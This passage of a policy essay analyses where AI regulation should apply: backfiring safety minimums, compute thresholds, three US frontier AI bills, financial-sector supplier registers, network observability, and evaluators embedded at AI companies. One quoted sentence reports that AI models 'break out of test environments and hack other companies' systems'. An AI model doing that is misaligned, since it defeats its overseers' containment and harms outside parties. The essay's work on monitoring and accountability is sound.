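Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone backfires in this way. The product ends up at the minimum, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue. In their example, the companies can also renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The split that maximises their combined profit then gives the generalist about 88 per cent of the revenue and leaves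 the specialist with no profit.

A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the generalist takes all the profit. Rules for both companies reach the same level of safety and leave both better off than no rule. The companies couldn't reach this outcome by agreement, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

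They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which products have performance as well as safety. The minimum backfired there too, again when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

None of this is evidence about real firms. The generalist in the game spends money on safety before any rule exists, whereas a real company that spends nothing could not cut back. The specialist has only one possible supplier, but many real customers can switch to another model if their provider neglects safety. The game also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and that everyone obeys. Still, the mechanism is simple enough that anyone drafting a rule for applications should ask which precautions model providers would drop once their customers were legally responsible for them.

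### Rules as interventions in an adaptive system

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues more broadly that laws that sort AI systems into risk categories assume firms will leave those systems as they are. Suppose a law puts strict duties on any program that decides who gets a loan. A lender could split its program into several smaller ones, none of which makes the decision by itself. The lender would appear to comply fully, but borrowers would notice no difference.

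Paz would have regulators treat each rule as an intervention whose effects they have to discover. They would map how firms and systems interact, simulate how firms might respond to a rule before adopting it, and revise the rule if compliance rose but harm didn't fall.

The evidence for this approach comes from student dropout. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) uses data on engineering students at one Argentine university, where the longest chain of prerequisites ran to fourteen courses and an early failure could delay everything after it. In simulations, removing barriers without improving students' preparation sometimes kept struggling students enrolled longer but didn't reduce dropout. This illustrates how a well-meant change can have a bad side effect, but firms, unlike students, can lobby legislators or move their headquarters abroad. Paz describes the AI version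 as a template that nobody has implemented and acknowledges that the data it needs don't yet exist. Nobody knows whether a regulator who followed it would do better than one who wrote a conventional rule and reviewed it every year.

### How laws choose their targets now

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both players in the backfiring game. Companies that supply high-risk applications, such as software for screening job candidates, must manage the risks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and explain their abilities and limits to developers who build on them, with some exceptions for openly released models. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

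The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based partly on how many businesses use it. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

A training threshold is easy to state, but it measures what went into a model, not how many firms depend on it. It also gets easier to cross as chips improve. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed would cross it in about five months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $7 million, which a start-up can afford. In October 2026, the investor David Sacks made this kind of objection to a draft bill with the same threshold that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according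 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The same threshold can miss strong models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more minor firms while still missing an efficient developer whose model is widely used.

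In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
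|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm that models do to third parties unintentionally |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

All three target the companies that build the most advanced models, as earlier drafts did. A federal bill that circulated in June left most companies that merely use AI outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

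In the twelve-firm example, these targets correspond to the model providers L1 and L2, which were in none of the minimum driver sets. They are still reasonable targets for a legislature worried about dangerous abilities, which appear first in the most advanced models. In the backfiring game, a rule for the generalist alone raises safety, but only to 0.75 in the table, because the specialist has no reason to do more than before.

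Delays before rules take effect also give firms time to adapt. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing quickly. A company could also use the delay to change its corporate structure, its suppliers or the bill's detailed rules.

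Firms also try to shape the law from the start. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. Sacks attacked the same draft for reaching too far, but both were criticizing a company's proposal for its own regulation. A realistic map would need an edge from such a company to the legislature as well as one in the other direction.

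### What financial regulators do differently

Financial regulators select firms by their place in a network. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities use these registers to designate critical suppliers. They consider what would happen to the financial system if a supplier failed, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it.

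Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using it, which puts pressure on the supplier through its customers.

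The registers would be as useful for AI as the designations. If a law required large users of AI to register their suppliers, the regulator would see many of the private deals missing from Cen and colleagues' map.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses a score to identify the systemically important ones. The score gives equal weight to size, connections with other financial firms, difficulty of replacement, complexity and cross-border business. A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3 per cent in every category scores 300. Banks that score 130 or more count as systemically important and must hold extra capital. For a bank scoring 300, the extra capital is 1.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

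Some banks have adapted to the score by reducing the activities that count towards it near the end of the year, when it is measured, and expanding them again afterwards. In 2024 the Committee proposed basing the scores on averages over the year. An AI regulator that scored companies on their number of business customers could expect similar behaviour. Companies might, for example, move customers to a subsidiary shortly before the count.

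### Which nodes should a regulator watch?

Spotting such behaviour requires sensors in the right places. *Observability of complex systems* (2013), by Liu, Slotine and Barabási, shows how to choose places from which the whole network is observable. In the linear model, the sensors' readings are

y = Cx

where the matrix C records which nodes have sensors. The mathematics is the same as for control with every edge reversed. A set of sensors makes a network observable exactly when inputs at the same nodes would make the reversed network controllable.

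In the twelve-firm example, the five applications are the only minimum driver set when the edges are reversed, so they are the firms that need sensors. Every upstream firm leaves traces in their histories.

For nonlinear systems, Liu, Slotine and Barabási grouped nodes into clusters in which every node can affect every other. A cluster that affects nothing outside itself must contain at least one sensor, because its state can't be inferred from nodes elsewhere. In the biochemical reaction models they studied, one sensor in each such cluster was nearly always enough. If applications A1 to A4 also influenced the router R, those five firms would form one cluster, and the regulator would need only two sensors, one in the cluster and one at A5.

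These results share a weakness with those on driver nodes. They show that the information reaches the sensor, but it may be too faint to use. A regulator couldn't realistically work out a foundry's problems from the behaviour of a translation app.

The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 avoid this weakness by observing the model provider directly. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

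Evaluators inside a company are well placed to spot dangers that arise before release. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained in a press release that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Someone inside the company may see such an incident within hours, while outsiders may never hear of it. But the evaluators can't see what customers do with a model unless the company shows them its usage records, and even those won't reveal whether an employer followed a hiring tool's bad advice.

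The companies also have some influence over what the evaluators report. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a campaign group, joined other groups in a letter to the Senate arguing that such commitments cover only what companies allow, and that independent audits should be mandatory. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) also calls for a law to extend independent monitoring to every company.

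Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by the company may worry about losing the contract, while a government evaluator of the kind in the SAFE AI Act would not. On the other hand, a company will find it harder to stage good behavior for evaluators who are on site all year than for an annual inspection.

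### A procedure for choosing targets

No single calculation in network control can choose targets for a regulator, but together the calculations suggest an order of work.

1. State the outcome. "Safer AI" is too vague to aim at. "Every hiring tool on sale in Europe passes a given test by 2028 and still passes it in 2030" says what has to change, by when and for how long.
2. Map the edges that carry this outcome and leave out the others. Registers like DORA's can supply the contracts, and past disruptions can help show which of them carry influence.
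3. Test each possible target. Check how much of the outcome it can reach, how much effort control through it would take, whether others can bypass it, and how it and its neighbours would respond.
4. Repeat the analysis with different assumptions about how the firms behave.
5. Choose the targets that do acceptably well under all of them, place sensors where the outcome will show, and set a date to start again.

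Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability*, give a reason for the fourth step. They built artificial systems in which they knew each node's influence, then compared a ranking based on a standard measure from linear control theory with one that followed each node's influence as the system changed. The two rankings agreed when the links between nodes were fixed or drifted smoothly. They diverged when the system switched between lasting regimes, and most of all when an influence changed sign.

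Influence among AI companies could plausibly change sign. If one company delays a release to do more testing, its rivals might do the same in a quiet market but rush to overtake it in a race. An analyst using a model fitted to the quiet years would then choose the wrong company. Kuskova and colleagues also found that both rankings became less accurate for very large disturbances, which is a reason to be wary of relying on either before a step as drastic as shutting a company down.

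The twelve-firm example shows how the comparison might work. Suppose the regulator wants every application to use only models with a certain safety filter. The table shows how many of the five applications the rule would still bind if they all tried to avoid it. Each column changes one assumption about the network.

| Firms under the rule | Network as drawn | Applications can buy from any provider | Applications can run an open-weight model on computers they own | New applications replace the old ones |
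|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Router R | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R and L1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| L1 and L2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Foundry F | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 to A5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| L1, L2 and A1 to A5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the original map, five of the seven choices look equally good. Regulating R and L1 fails as soon as the applications can go directly to L2. Regulating the foundry does well in three columns, but the foundry can only withhold chips and cannot install a filter. A rule that covers only the applications misses any that appear later, and if the rule were weak, the providers might drop their own precautions.

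Only the last choice still works after each change on its own, and it requires controlling seven firms instead of one or two. It would fail if two of the changes happened together, so that new applications ran open-weight models. A regulator might accept that risk, or might decide that the extra inspections cost more than they are worth. The table isn't enough to decide between these, but it shows which assumption each choice depends on, so the regulator can monitor that assumption. If the rule covers only L1 and L2, for example, the regulator would monitor the share of applications that run open-weight models.

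### When control itself is the danger

If a regulator can steer the whole ecosystem from one node, so can a criminal, a hostile state or an incompetent official. A ranking of the best places to intervene would therefore interest an attacker as much as a regulator. Kuskova and colleagues also warn that a node with high leverage may be a "fragile amplifier", which passes shocks on destructively.

Honest mistakes also spread further from a central node. Suppose one body approves models for all five applications and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. Such a mistake would make all five applications dangerous at once. If five separate bodies each checked one application with the same error rate, the chance of at least one mistake would rise to about 23 per cent, but the chance of all five failing together would fall to about 3 in 10 million, provided their mistakes were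 independent. Separate checks therefore make sense when a failure everywhere at once would be much worse than the same number of failures spread over time, but they help less if a single dangerous application could cause a catastrophe.

Capture is harder to quantify. Cen and colleagues list several worries about the top of the AI supply chain, including that dominant companies could neutralise policymakers. A regulator that supervises only three or four companies is especially vulnerable, because it depends on them for information and its staff may hope to work for them later. Supervising more firms reduces this risk but takes more staff, and small firms may struggle with rules that a large company's lawyers can easily handle.

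All three American proposals would give one department the power to block a model, so the limits on that power matter. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as "targeted" and promises due process. States could also adopt stronger protections, so a captured federal regulator would not be the only regulator. Stronger state laws would help if the federal regulator were too lenient, but not if it blocked models for political reasons, in which case companies would have to rely on the courts.

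The companies that run the central nodes already have power over them, so leaving those nodes alone would not remove the danger. Anthropic could switch off two models for the whole world in an afternoon before any law on frontier AI existed. Requiring such a company to publish its test results or admit evaluators puts a check on that power without letting anyone else switch models off. A licensing system gives the licensing body that ability too, so the case for it has to be stronger.
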